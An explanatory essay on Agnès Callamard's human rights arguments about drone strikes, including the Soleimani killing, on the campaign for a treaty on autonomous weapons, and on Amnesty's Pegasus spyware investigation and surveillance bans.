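# Agnès Callamard on drones, autonomous weapons and human rights limits on AI

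## Callamard's career and the 2020 UN report on drone killings

Agnès Callamard, born in France in 1963, is Secretary General of the human rights organisation Amnesty International. She has argued, first as a UN investigator and then at Amnesty, that human rights law limits what states and companies may do with drones, autonomous weapons, surveillance tools and artificial intelligence. From 1998 to 2001 she ran the office of Pierre Sané, then Amnesty's Secretary General. In 2004 she became executive director of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, and in 2013 she became director of Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project.

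The UN Human Rights Council appointed Callamard Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions in 2016, according to *Agnès Callamard*, a profile from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert who reports to the UN but does not speak for it. In 2019 she led an inquiry into the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and she said afterwards that a senior Saudi official had twice threatened to have her killed if the UN did not rein her in. That year she also called for a halt to sales of spyware, software that secretly copies a phone's contents and monitors its user. She left the UN post in March 2021 and returned to Amnesty as its head.

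### Three bodies of law and a separate test for privacy

Callamard (2020) set out her case on armed drones for the Human Rights Council in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (A/HRC/44/38). Targeted killing is the intentional, premeditated use of lethal force against a chosen person, by any weapon. Callamard writes that a drone strike must satisfy three bodies of law at once to be lawful.

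- The law on the use of force between states (*jus ad bellum*) comes from the UN Charter. It forbids a state to use force against or inside another unless the Security Council authorises it, the territorial state consents, or the attacker is defending itself against an armed attack under Article 51.
- Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only during such a conflict. It permits attacks on combatants, and on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must distinguish these people from other civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions.
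- Human rights law binds states toward individuals in peace and war. It allows deliberate killing only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

Complying with one body of law does not excuse breaching another, so a state may have a good claim of self-defence and still kill a particular person unlawfully. But humanitarian law and human rights law can conflict. For example, an army at war may bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, while police may not shoot a sleeping suspect.

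In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the law of war, as the more specialised law, decides which wartime killings are arbitrary. Callamard finds that rule less clear than it looks, and notes that the Court did not repeat it in its 2005 judgment on Congo's case against Uganda. She would apply the law of war and human rights law together, considering how near the fighting was, how much control the attacker had, and whether an arrest was feasible. Her model is a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that soldiers who can arrest and try a terrorist should do that instead of killing.

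A state may limit the right to privacy for ordinary reasons, unlike the right to life. A law must provide for the limit, which must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and not do more harm than good. Lawyers call this the necessity and proportionality test. (The law of war also uses both words, but there proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage.) The drone report does not use the test, but later arguments about surveillance depend on it.

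### The spread of drones and the "surgical strike"

Callamard borrows the phrase "second drone age" for the period in which armed drones spread from a few states to many. By 2020, according to figures she took from the think tank New America, at least 102 countries had military drones, and around 40 had armed ones or were acquiring them. Eleven states had allegedly used drones since 2015, including for targeted killings, and at least 20 armed groups had obtained drones of some kind. Drones are cheap, easy to disown and safe for the people who launch them, and she worries that this makes it politically easier to use force. She acknowledges that special forces also carry out targeted killings, and applies her legal findings to every method.

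Callamard calls it a myth that drone strikes are surgical, as military officials often describe them, largely because an accurate weapon is of little use when the intelligence about who is at the target is wrong. A "personality strike" targets a specific individual, while a "signature strike" targets people because they carry weapons or make bombs and because their age, sex and other metadata match what analysts associate with terrorists. Where many men carry rifles, these criteria will also fit people who threaten nobody. She calls signature strikes "immensely problematic", but thinks mistakes are inevitable in both kinds because both depend on long chains of informers and analysts.

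Her casualty figures vary in quality. The most striking is that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–2011 were ten times more likely than conventional air attacks to cause civilian casualties. It comes from an interview with the analyst Lawrence Lewis about classified data, which outsiders cannot check. For Yemen, she reports that repeated strikes on 17 men killed 273 other people.

In paragraph 19(c), Callamard gives the wrong date for drone strikes in Pakistan and attributes them to the wrong country. She writes that Pakistani strikes in 2015 missed the 24 men they targeted and killed 874 other people, 142 of them children. Her source is a November 2014 study of the US drone programme by the legal charity Reprieve, so the strikes were American and the figures cannot be for 2015. Paragraph 8 should have made her doubt this, since she writes there that Pakistan first used an armed drone in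 2015, in an operation to kill three people. Her point about missed targets still holds, but anyone who quotes the paragraph will blame the wrong government.

But she also reports evidence that better training, coordination and review of past strikes have reduced civilian casualties in armed conflicts, which suggests that much of the danger lies in how armed forces use drones.

### Three distortions of self-defence

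Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself shortly before an attack as well as during one, but only against a threat that leaves "no moment of deliberation", in the words of the nineteenth-century Caroline case. Callamard argues that over the past two decades a few influential states have stretched this exception in ways she calls distortions of time, geography and sovereignty.

The distortion of time concerns the word "imminent". In the wider reading, an attack counts as imminent if the state might lose its chance to prevent it by waiting longer, even when nobody knows the date or the place. Drone Wars UK's *New UN Special Rapporteur report on armed drones and targeted killing*, a campaign group's commentary, links this reading to Jeremy Wright, a former UK Attorney General.

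States that take the wider reading hold that, once they have lawfully used force against an armed group, they need not show imminence again and may pursue its members into any country that harbours them. Callamard notes that the Red Cross rejects the idea of a single global war and wants lawyers to classify each situation separately. These states also claim a right to strike inside a country without its consent if its government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Callamard answers, citing rulings of the International Court of Justice, that the host state must itself be responsible for the group's acts for such a strike to be lawful.

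Most governments have not objected to any of this, and some scholars take their silence for consent. Callamard disagrees, because states do not routinely learn of the letters in which others claim self-defence. A Harvard study she cites found that the Security Council responded formally to only about a tenth of these letters between 1945 and 2018.

### The strike of 3 January 2020

A US drone struck a convoy leaving Baghdad airport shortly after 1 a.m. on 3 January 2020, killing Qasem Soleimani, commander of the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. The strike also killed Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, deputy commander of Iraq's Popular Mobilization Forces, along with four of his men and four members of the Guards. According to Callamard, this was the first known time a state had invoked self-defence to justify attacking another state's official in a third country.

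Callamard first had to decide which law governed Soleimani's killing. If the US and Iran had been in an armed conflict, he could have been a lawful target as a combatant. She applied human rights law because neither country had considered itself at war with the other, before or after the strike, and because the strike hit a civilian setting, away from active hostilities, in a country that was not a belligerent. In her view, the US still had human rights duties in Baghdad because it exercised power over Soleimani's life by tracking him and then choosing to kill him.

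By that standard, the killing was unlawful. A drone strike takes planning, and she saw no sign that the United States had considered any alternative. It had produced no evidence that Soleimani posed an imminent threat to life, and no evidence at all about the other nine.

The annex contradicts itself about whether five of the dead were civilians. Paragraph 48 calls them "civilians of Iraq", but paragraph 12 gives everyone in the convoy military status, and a footnote adds that Iraq had brought the Popular Mobilization Forces into its military in 2016. Callamard may have meant "citizens", the word she uses elsewhere. The difference matters little under human rights law, because a soldier who threatens nobody has the same right to life as a civilian, but it would matter a good deal under humanitarian law, where the five would count as civilian casualties rather than combatants.

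Callamard separately examined the US claim of self-defence, which she took from the letter the US sent to the Security Council under Article 51 on 8 January, five days after the strike. The US cited a series of past attacks and said it wanted to deter further ones and weaken the militias that Iran supported. She noted that an Iranian drone had threatened a US ship and Iran had shot down a US drone, but both incidents happened in the summer of 2019 and were long over. The attacks on commercial shipping and Saudi Arabia had other victims, none of whom had asked the US to use force on their behalf.

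That left militia attacks on bases in Iraq where Americans were present. The US wrote that the Quds Force "backed" these militias but did not claim that Iran controlled them, and the International Court of Justice does not treat supplying weapons or logistics as an armed attack. The US did not mention an imminent attack anywhere in the letter. President Trump and other officials spoke of one in public but gave no basis for it, while the Attorney General called imminence a "red herring". Callamard allows that secret intelligence might have supplied the missing evidence. In that case, she writes, the US should have taken it to the Security Council in a form that protected its sources.

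Iraq had not consented, and the US did not explain in its letter why it did not need consent. Callamard therefore counts the strike as a use of force against Iraq as well as Iran. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine, even if valid, would not help the US, because states have used it against armed groups, whereas Soleimani was a visiting official and the US had not even consulted Iraq, its partner.

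This part of the argument matters more than its late place in the annex suggests, because a reader who rejects Callamard's choice of human rights law can still reach her verdict. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that a state that kills through an act of aggression automatically violates the right to life. If the strike was aggression against Iraq, the deaths were arbitrary whether or not humanitarian law also applied. The argument depends on the Committee's interpretation, because the treaty's article on the right to life does not mention aggression.

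She applied the same rule to Iran, which fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq on 8 January, injuring more than 100 US service members. Iran also invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter without pointing to any imminent or continuing attack. Both strikes looked to her like retaliation, which the Charter does not permit.

Most of her recommendations concern scrutiny. She says the Security Council should debate every Article 51 claim in formal session, and the Secretary-General should set up inquiries into targeted killings by drone. She also wants the UN human rights office to track strikes and casualties in an annual report. She recommends that states agree on standards for drones through an open multilateral process or, failing that, that like-minded states convene experts to draft them. Exporters, she says, should tighten controls and monitor how buyers use the weapons. According to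 *UN report* (Mekay, 2020), the Trump administration announced looser restrictions on drone exports a few days after her report came out.

### Objections to her findings

The United States Institute of Peace's *UN: Soleimani Killing "Unlawful"* reprints the American reply. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called her conclusions "spurious" and defended the strike in nearly the same terms as the Article 51 letter, as a response to an escalating series of attacks and a way to deter Iran and degrade the Quds Force. He did not address her argument that past attacks and deterrence are not grounds for self-defence.

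The State Department's spokesperson, Morgan Ortagus, accused Callamard of whitewashing Soleimani's past, but the annex lists the sanctions against him and reports that the Guards had shot Iranian protesters. In an interview quoted by Informed Comment (2020), Callamard argued that a person's past involvement in abuses or terrorism does not make killing them lawful. The annex adds that the US should have worked with others to bring Soleimani before an international court.

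A better defence is that Washington had evidence it could not publish. Meg Strickler, a lawyer with the International Bar Association's war crimes committee, took this view in an interview with Mekay. In the same article, Federica D'Alessandra of Oxford thought the US case failed even if one accepts pre-emptive self-defence, because Washington had presented no evidence of Soleimani's plans. Callamard's demand for protected disclosure addresses the problem of secret evidence, though a government would have to trust the Security Council with its intelligence.

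Callamard has more difficulty answering the "first shot" doctrine, which holds that humanitarian law applies from the first use of force by one state against another, however brief. She acknowledges that the 2016 and 2017 Red Cross commentaries on the Geneva Conventions take this view. If so, the strike itself started an armed conflict in which a general was a lawful target. She objects that the US and Iran might then have fought dozens of wars in six months, or one, or none, depending on which incidents count. The war zone on 3 January would have consisted of a car and the asphalt around it. More seriously, every soldier in the world could become a legitimate target at any moment. She also cites bodies that require more intense or prolonged fighting, including a committee of the International Law Association.

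In *Iran, The Targeted Killing of General Soleimani*, a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook, Rešlová asks students whether a few awkward results are reason enough to drop the doctrine. She also asks whether all soldiers are legitimate targets anyway once a state decides to attack their country. The second question points to a weakness in Callamard's argument. Humanitarian law has always exposed soldiers to attack in wartime, and the UN Charter's ban on starting a war protects them in peacetime. The outcome Callamard fears follows only if governments treat an attack as lawful whenever it complies with the law of war, and she herself says that such compliance is not enough. Callamard also concedes that there may be valid reasons to apply humanitarian law here, including the duties it would have imposed on the US toward Iraqi civilians.

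Callamard summarises other scholars who argued that a war had already begun with attacks on US forces in Iraq in November and December 2019. On their view, Soleimani was an enemy combatant and the other nine deaths were proportionate collateral damage. She replies that, to her knowledge, no government or UN body had spoken of a war at the time, that it is unreasonable to discover one afterwards, and that these scholars overlooked the fact that the strike took place on Iraqi territory. The last reply is the strongest. The first cannot settle the matter because, as she accepts, an armed conflict can exist whatever the parties call it.

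In a footnote, Callamard reports a different worry raised by Eliav Lieblich. States such as the US deny that their human rights duties apply abroad, so if humanitarian law did not apply either, the strike might fall under no law at all. Callamard answers that the US is an outlier, that international courts have applied human rights treaties to conduct abroad, and that the ban on arbitrary killing binds every state. This is a good answer about what the law requires, but it is less reassuring about a government that rejects that law, and she admits that a "black hole" could result.

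### Later killings of state officials

In 2020 Callamard warned that states might begin to kill senior military officials outside an obvious war, and justify it by calling the target a terrorist who posed a future threat. Two wars with Iran have since begun with strikes that killed senior Iranian figures. Israel began the first, a twelve-day war in 2025, with a bombing campaign on 13 June (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amnesty Accuses Iran of Firing Cluster Munitions at Israel*). The opening strikes killed Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, and Hossein Salami, commander of the Revolutionary Guards. On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel began a larger war by killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures.

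In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta treat the killings of Soleimani and Khamenei as part of the same decline in that norm. In 2020 the United States had at least started by claiming self-defence. In 2026, they write, the United States and Israel focused on Khamenei's record in their statements and offered no credible legal basis for killing him. They list drones and AI-assisted targeting among the methods states now use for such killings.

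Their account drew two replies on the same site, Verfassungsblog. *Killing Khamenei* (2026) shares the concern but disputes that Khamenei died outside an armed conflict. *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026) argues that no general norm forbids killing state leaders, though particular rules may protect them in some circumstances. On 4 March, Israel's defence minister threatened to assassinate Khamenei's successor as well, according to Verfassungsblog.

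Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* separates the legal questions much as Callamard did but reaches a different result. The article concludes that the US and Israel plainly broke the UN Charter by attacking, but that most of the leaders they killed were probably, or at least arguably, lawful targets under humanitarian law. It dates the armed conflict between the US and Iran from the first American strike, which is the first-shot view in practice. It also acknowledges that another state could arguably defend a surprise strike on an American president or an Israeli prime minister in the same way. Lawfare, by contrast, accepts Soleimani as a lawful target but not Khamenei.

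Callamard's warning has partly come true. Governments now openly kill senior officials of other states, and the targets have risen from a general to a head of state. But she feared isolated killings without a war, and the killings of 2025 and 2026 began full-scale wars. The order of events also does not show that the strike on Soleimani caused the later killings, since Duroy and Trenta trace the change to American and Israeli practice after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

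As Amnesty's Secretary General, Callamard has spoken about the 2026 war more than about the killings that began it. In a 3 March statement (Amnesty International, 2026), she said that unlawful acts by influential states accelerate the erosion of global norms. In April, Amnesty International's *Trapped between unlawful attacks by the USA/Israel and internal deadly repression* (2026) found that the attack on Iran violated the UN Charter. When the US and Iran signed a deal in June, she repeated that finding in Amnesty International's *US-Iran deal must centre human rights* (2026). As in 2020, she condemned both sides, saying that the attacks had triggered unlawful acts by Iran. She did not say in either statement whether killing Khamenei and the other officials was unlawful. But the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it was "appalled" by the killings and that extrajudicial killing was no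 way to deliver justice, according to The New Arab's *UN Iran probe condemns US-Israeli targeted killing of officials*.

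## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In a drone strike like the one that killed Soleimani, a crew watches the target on a screen and a person decides when to fire. Once someone activates an autonomous weapons system, it uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person deciding when to fire. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes a fuller definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in which the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The person who launched it does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where it will strike.

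Using an autonomous weapon to target people who match a pattern is similar to the signature strikes that Callamard criticised in 2020, in which analysts selected the people who fitted. But with an autonomous weapon, no analyst checks the match before the weapon fires.

### How the campaign began

Callamard did not mention autonomous weapons in the recommendations of her drone report, although her predecessor as Special Rapporteur, Christof Heyns, had raised the issue at the Human Rights Council in May 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), Heyns asked states to halt all work on these weapons, from testing to use, until governments had agreed on an international framework. In 2014 he urged UN bodies to consider less-lethal autonomous weapons and police use, as well as use in war.

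Campaign groups launched the Stop Killer Robots coalition in April 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. Amnesty was a founding member, eight years before Callamard became its head. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons of war, agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Amnesty International reported that by 2018, 26 states wanted a total ban and China wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous weapons. France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the UK and the US opposed binding prohibitions.

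In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and, as the ICRC later noted, called for urgent negotiations on binding rules. That month, Callamard said in Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* that autonomous machines would make life and death decisions "without empathy or compassion". She said they could not analyse people's intentions, judge whether an attack was proportionate or refuse an illegal order, and might not recognise an attempt to surrender. She also worried about growing autonomy in police equipment, including systems that use data to predict crime. She welcomed the decision to work in other forums because the CCW talks had stalled.

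Some of these objections depend on the state of the technology. Engineers might one day build a weapon that reliably recognises a white flag, and Callamard would then have to rely on her objection that a machine has no compassion.

She later spoke more broadly about military technology. In April 2024 she called AI, facial recognition and spyware potential "pernicious enablers" of human rights violations, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *AI*. Later that year she joined a Web Summit debate in Lisbon that became the podcast episode *How AI is Changing Warfare* (2025).

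### What the treaty would ban and regulate

Amnesty described the treaty it wants in an April 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024). It has four parts:

- a ban on systems that by their nature nobody can use with meaningful human control
- a ban on systems that the presence of a person sets off, or that use human characteristics as a target profile
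- regulation of all other autonomous weapons
- a duty on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and in 2015 Amnesty noted that it had no agreed legal definition. Broadly, it means that a person must understand and control enough about a weapon's targets, place, time and effects to judge each attack and answer for it. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a more practical version, in which operators must understand how the system behaves in its surroundings and be able to limit where it works, for how long and against what. The coalition's *Our policies* gives examples of weapons that fail the test, such as one that could change its type of target during an operation without human approval. The coalition would also ban weapons that target people, even if a human has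 control.

Much of the apparent softening in Amnesty's position since 2015 comes from its broader definition of autonomous weapons. In 2015 it wanted a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it called a weapon autonomous only if it lacked effective human control. Its 2024 definition covers any weapon that applies force because of sensor input rather than an immediate human command, which includes many systems Amnesty does not want to ban.

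One of these is the loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction* (Sabeh, 2025), an article for Amnesty's US section, lists loitering munitions and missile defences among the weapons that states should regulate. If an army launches a loitering munition against tanks and an operator watches the video and orders the strike, the munition is not acting autonomously and neither ban applies. If the munition selects the tank itself, it is autonomous, but its target is a vehicle rather than a person, so whether it is banned depends on human control.

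If a commander confines a munition to a few square kilometres for half an hour, knows that the only vehicles there are enemy armour, and knows how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the commander can foresee roughly what the munition will hit. Amnesty's proposed treaty would allow this attack under rules that require such limits. The treaty would ban a munition whose search area or flight time nobody can restrict.

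The ban on targeting people would protect a soldier on foot but not a tank's crew, even though software chooses the fatal attack in both cases. One practical reason for this distinction is the risk of mistakes, since a tank is a military object whoever drives it, while a person may be a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. That risk does not explain why death by algorithm would violate the soldier's dignity but not the crew's.

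### Why Amnesty wants the treaty to cover police

The CCW applies only to armed conflict. Its first article excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, so a new protocol would still let police use weapons that it banned armies from using. Amnesty pointed this out in 2015, adding that soldiers often do police work and that weapons of war are common outside wars.

Police use weapons almost exclusively against people, so Amnesty's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out all autonomous weapons in policing, including less-lethal ones. Amnesty argues that human rights law already requires this. An officer must keep reassessing whether force is still necessary, which a machine with fixed instructions cannot do. A machine that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour would, according to Amnesty, be too unpredictable for meaningful human control.

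This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because engineers can restrict what an adaptive machine may do without predicting each of its choices, and police officers are unpredictable too. A simpler argument in the same submission is harder to answer. Under UN standards, officers should persuade, negotiate and calm people down before they use force, and a weapon that fires when its sensors find a match does none of this.

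Amnesty also fears it is a "short step" from existing police databases to weapons that search for suspects by their faces or other biometric data. It gives no example of a police force that has done this.

### Four arguments and the objections to them

In war, the right to life supports a treaty less strongly, because soldiers may kill enemy combatants who pose no imminent threat. Opponents of a treaty can add that humanitarian law already forbids the worst uses. If the army in the example programmed its munition to attack pickup trucks, which farmers and fighters both drive, the attack would be indiscriminate, and so illegal without a new treaty.

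The ICRC accepts that humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons but says the law "does not provide all the answers". It argues that with new rules, developers would know what they may build before they build it. This argument is more persuasive than Sabeh's claim that existing law already requires an accountable human to decide on every killing. The main military powers dispute her claim. A treaty would mostly confirm existing law if she is right, but states would have to accept a new restriction if she is wrong.

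A treaty might also lead to deaths that autonomous weapons could have avoided. A machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and since it has no life to protect, it could wait longer before firing at someone who may be a civilian. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, covers potential benefits as well as concerns. Armed forces might make these weapons safer with practice, as Callamard's report suggests they did with drones.

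There is little combat evidence to settle the matter. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) cited experts as saying that nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly. Campaigners often sound more certain. In November, an Amnesty programme director called autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026). Both statements can be true, since missile defences and loitering munitions fit the broad definition. Some reports come closer to what campaigners fear. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cites one of munitions that users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

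If machines spared more civilians, the case for a treaty would depend more on the argument from dignity. Campaigners hold that a weapon that processes a person as sensor data treats that person as an object. A sceptic can reply that artillery crews have killed people they never saw for more than a century, and that the victim dies either way. Anti-personnel landmines are the closest precedent, since a person's presence sets them off and most states have banned them. But states banned mines largely because they go on maiming civilians long after a war ends. A loitering munition that disarms itself after an hour would not do this, so only part of the case against mines applies to it.

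A narrower argument is that these weapons may be biased. Sabeh writes that algorithms that sort people inherit bias from their training data, and Amnesty's submission cites a UN expert's warning that facial recognition can lead to profiling by race, ethnicity or gender. Developers can measure and reduce bias, and soldiers are biased too. However, a flaw in software is repeated in every copy of the weapon, and peacetime tests may not reveal how the weapon will behave among the people of a particular war zone. Even an unbiased system could kill the wrong people if its target profile were too broad, as with signature strikes.

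Amnesty borrows the phrase "accountability vacuum" from Heyns. Human rights law binds states and individuals, not machines. UN policing principles hold commanders responsible if they did not do everything they could to stop unlawful force that they knew, or should have known, their officers were using. Lawyers would struggle to prove this against a commander who could not have predicted what an autonomous weapon would do.

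"Vacuum" is too strong a word, though. Le Monde (2026), in an article carried on the website of Amnesty's Belgian section, explains that a machine commits no fault and that responsibility for a war crime depends on the chain of human decisions. A state also remains responsible for its armed forces, whichever weapon they use. Autonomy can, however, make individual guilt harder to prove. The ICRC made this more modest claim in a joint appeal with the UN in August 2026, warning that responsibility for errors and breaches "becomes harder to establish".

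### Verification and the main military powers

According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, some states say one would be hard to draft because the technology is so new. Disagreement over definitions is probably manageable, since many treaties began with disputed terms. Verification is harder because the same aircraft can wait for a pilot's order or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an inspector cannot see the difference from outside. An army could also follow the treaty in peacetime, then install an update that allows autonomous attacks when war came. Investigators could examine a weapon's records after a suspicious attack, but only if its owner kept them and handed them over. Amnesty's four-part outline includes no inspection system.

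The governments most likely to build autonomous weapons may also refuse to sign a treaty on them. When the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiations in December 2021, Verity Coyle, then a senior adviser at Amnesty, proposed in a statement published by Amnesty International UK that willing states negotiate elsewhere, as they had on landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties stigmatized the weapons even among some governments that did not join. But the United States, Russia and China stayed outside both, and in 2025 several European states bordering Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, perhaps more, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

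### AI that proposes targets for people to approve

Armies already use AI to suggest whom or what to attack. Swissinfo (2024) cites a news report that Lavender, software developed by the Israeli army, identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. If a person reviews each name and orders the attack, the software is not an autonomous weapon under Amnesty's definition, however much that person relies on it.

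Human review of proposed targets may be superficial. Le Monde writes that people can judge a target properly only if they can check the data behind it and are trained well enough to spot the algorithm's mistakes. An officer who quickly approves a long list without knowing why the software chose each name has formal control but exercises little judgement.

Others have since warned about these systems. In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals said in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks and creating new risks for accountability. In November 2026 Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, described in *AI in conflict* a dystopia in which algorithmic profiling turns target selection into a "factory of targets".

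Campaigners sometimes treat autonomous weapons and AI targeting software as one technology. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, spoke in November 2026 of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". The distinction matters for the treaty because neither of the bans Amnesty proposes would stop an army from using software like Lavender. Amnesty's proposed duty to keep meaningful human control over all use of force might, but only if negotiators specified how much time and information a person needs before approving a strike.

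### The Geneva conference of November 2026

After 2021, supporters of a treaty took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where they did not need every government's consent. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution proposed by Austria, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024). Secretary-General António Guterres then called for a binding instrument by 2026, as Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reported. The Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in May 2025, and Amnesty was due to speak at a side event, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

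The CCW's 128 members, who still had the power to open CCW negotiations, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their next review conference. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Early on 21 November, after overnight talks, the members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate".

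The members did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. They also have not settled which weapons it will ban and which it will only regulate. According to The New Indian Express, countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to bind themselves.

Some press reports presented the result as an advance because governments had agreed to draft something after 13 years of discussion. In June, however, the ICRC (2026) had asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol, and afterwards the ICRC (2026) regretted that they had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Coyle, by then at Human Rights Watch, called it "disappointing". The most accurate description may be "minimal consensus", from the law professor Ziegler's (2026)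 *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The ICRC's stricter judgement fits the facts better. Government experts already had a draft text before the conference, so permission to draft was a smaller gain than it sounded. The United States or Russia can still block the outcome in two years' time. Even a strong CCW protocol would not apply to the police, so Amnesty would get only part of what it wants.

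## Spyware, facial recognition and the EU AI Act

Callamard judged drone strikes mainly by the right to life. Surveillance interferes first with privacy, so she and Amnesty judge it by the looser test of necessity and proportionality. They conclude that some tools, including the spyware Pegasus, fail this test no matter who uses them. Pegasus is not an AI system, but Amnesty's argument against it is nearly the same as its argument against facial recognition.

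### The Pegasus Project

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. An operator enters a phone number, and the system checks what kind of phone it is, whether it is switched on and which apps it has. Some attacks work only if the target taps a link. Someone posing as the parent of a missing girl sent such a link to the Mexican journalist Carmen Aristegui. Other attacks exploit flaws in apps such as WhatsApp or iMessage and need no action from the owner. Once Pegasus is on the phone, the operator can copy messages, photos and contacts, and switch on the microphone and camera.

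Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) analyses company documents that emerged from a US lawsuit. It adds that operators can collect passwords, which may let them read online accounts after the infection ends. In its training material, NSO suggests infecting the phones of people close to hard-to-reach targets.

In July 2021 more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations published the Pegasus Project. They worked from a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers, which Amnesty had obtained with Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit in Paris.

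Amnesty's Security Lab looked for traces of Pegasus in records that iPhones keep of the programs they run. Amnesty International (2021) reports that the phone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist, contacted a Pegasus server on 11 February 2019 and ran a program called "bh" about ten seconds later. The same name appears in a copy of Pegasus that researchers had recovered in 2016 from an attack on an activist in the United Arab Emirates. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* supported the method. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had compiled its own list of suspicious program names, and 28 of them matched names on Amnesty's list of 45.

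The Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the leaked list, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters that took part in the project. It found successful infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14. The tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Reporters had to identify the owners and get access to their phones, so the 67 were not a random sample and the rates cannot be applied to the whole list.

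A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone or even tried to. OCCRP acknowledges that reporters could not show who compiled the list or how. The best evidence in 2021 came from 27 phones, on which the Lab found 84 traces of Pegasus whose timing closely matched when the numbers appeared on the list, 59 of them within 20 minutes.

NSO denied that these were targets. Its lawyers suggested that the numbers came from lookups in a home location register, a database that phone companies use to see whether a phone is on the network. Even if they did, the numbers could still be targets, because Pegasus performs such a lookup before it attacks. The court documents have since made the denial harder to believe. Amnesty International found that two phone numbers from NSO's own demonstrations in May 2019 also appear on the leaked list. An NSO representative reported a failed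 infection of one of them on the same day the list records its selection.

In a statement from Amnesty International, Callamard said the findings "blow apart" any claim by NSO that such attacks are rare. The list cannot show what share of all use was abuse. Reporters identified just over 1,000 of the numbers' owners, at least 188 of them journalists. But journalists are easier to identify than criminals, and some numbers did belong to suspected criminals. Still, 188 journalists is a lot for a product that NSO says is only for fighting crime and terrorism.

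Callamard demanded an immediate moratorium on the export, sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until the industry could show that it respected human rights. Days later, in Amnesty International's *Scale of secretive cyber surveillance 'an international human rights crisis'* (2021), she called NSO "just one company" in a dangerous industry. She also argued against NSO in an opinion article, *NSO Group Spyware is the must-have tool for repressive governments* (2021).

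Callamard had also called for a moratorium as Special Rapporteur, most prominently in January 2020 with David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression. The United Nations' *UN experts call for investigation* (2020) contains their statement on the alleged hacking of Jeff Bezos, owner of the Washington Post, through a WhatsApp account belonging to the Saudi crown prince. The evidence was weaker than in the Pegasus Project because analysts inferred the attack largely from a jump in the data leaving Bezos's phone after a video file arrived.

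Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights*, from November 2025, goes further than a moratorium and proposes a permanent ban on "highly invasive spyware". This means spyware that takes everything on a phone by default and can't be limited to what an investigation needs, or whose use no outsider can audit. A judge can weigh the interception of one suspect's calls against the crime, but approving Pegasus also hands over the suspect's photos, passwords and private conversations with everyone else.

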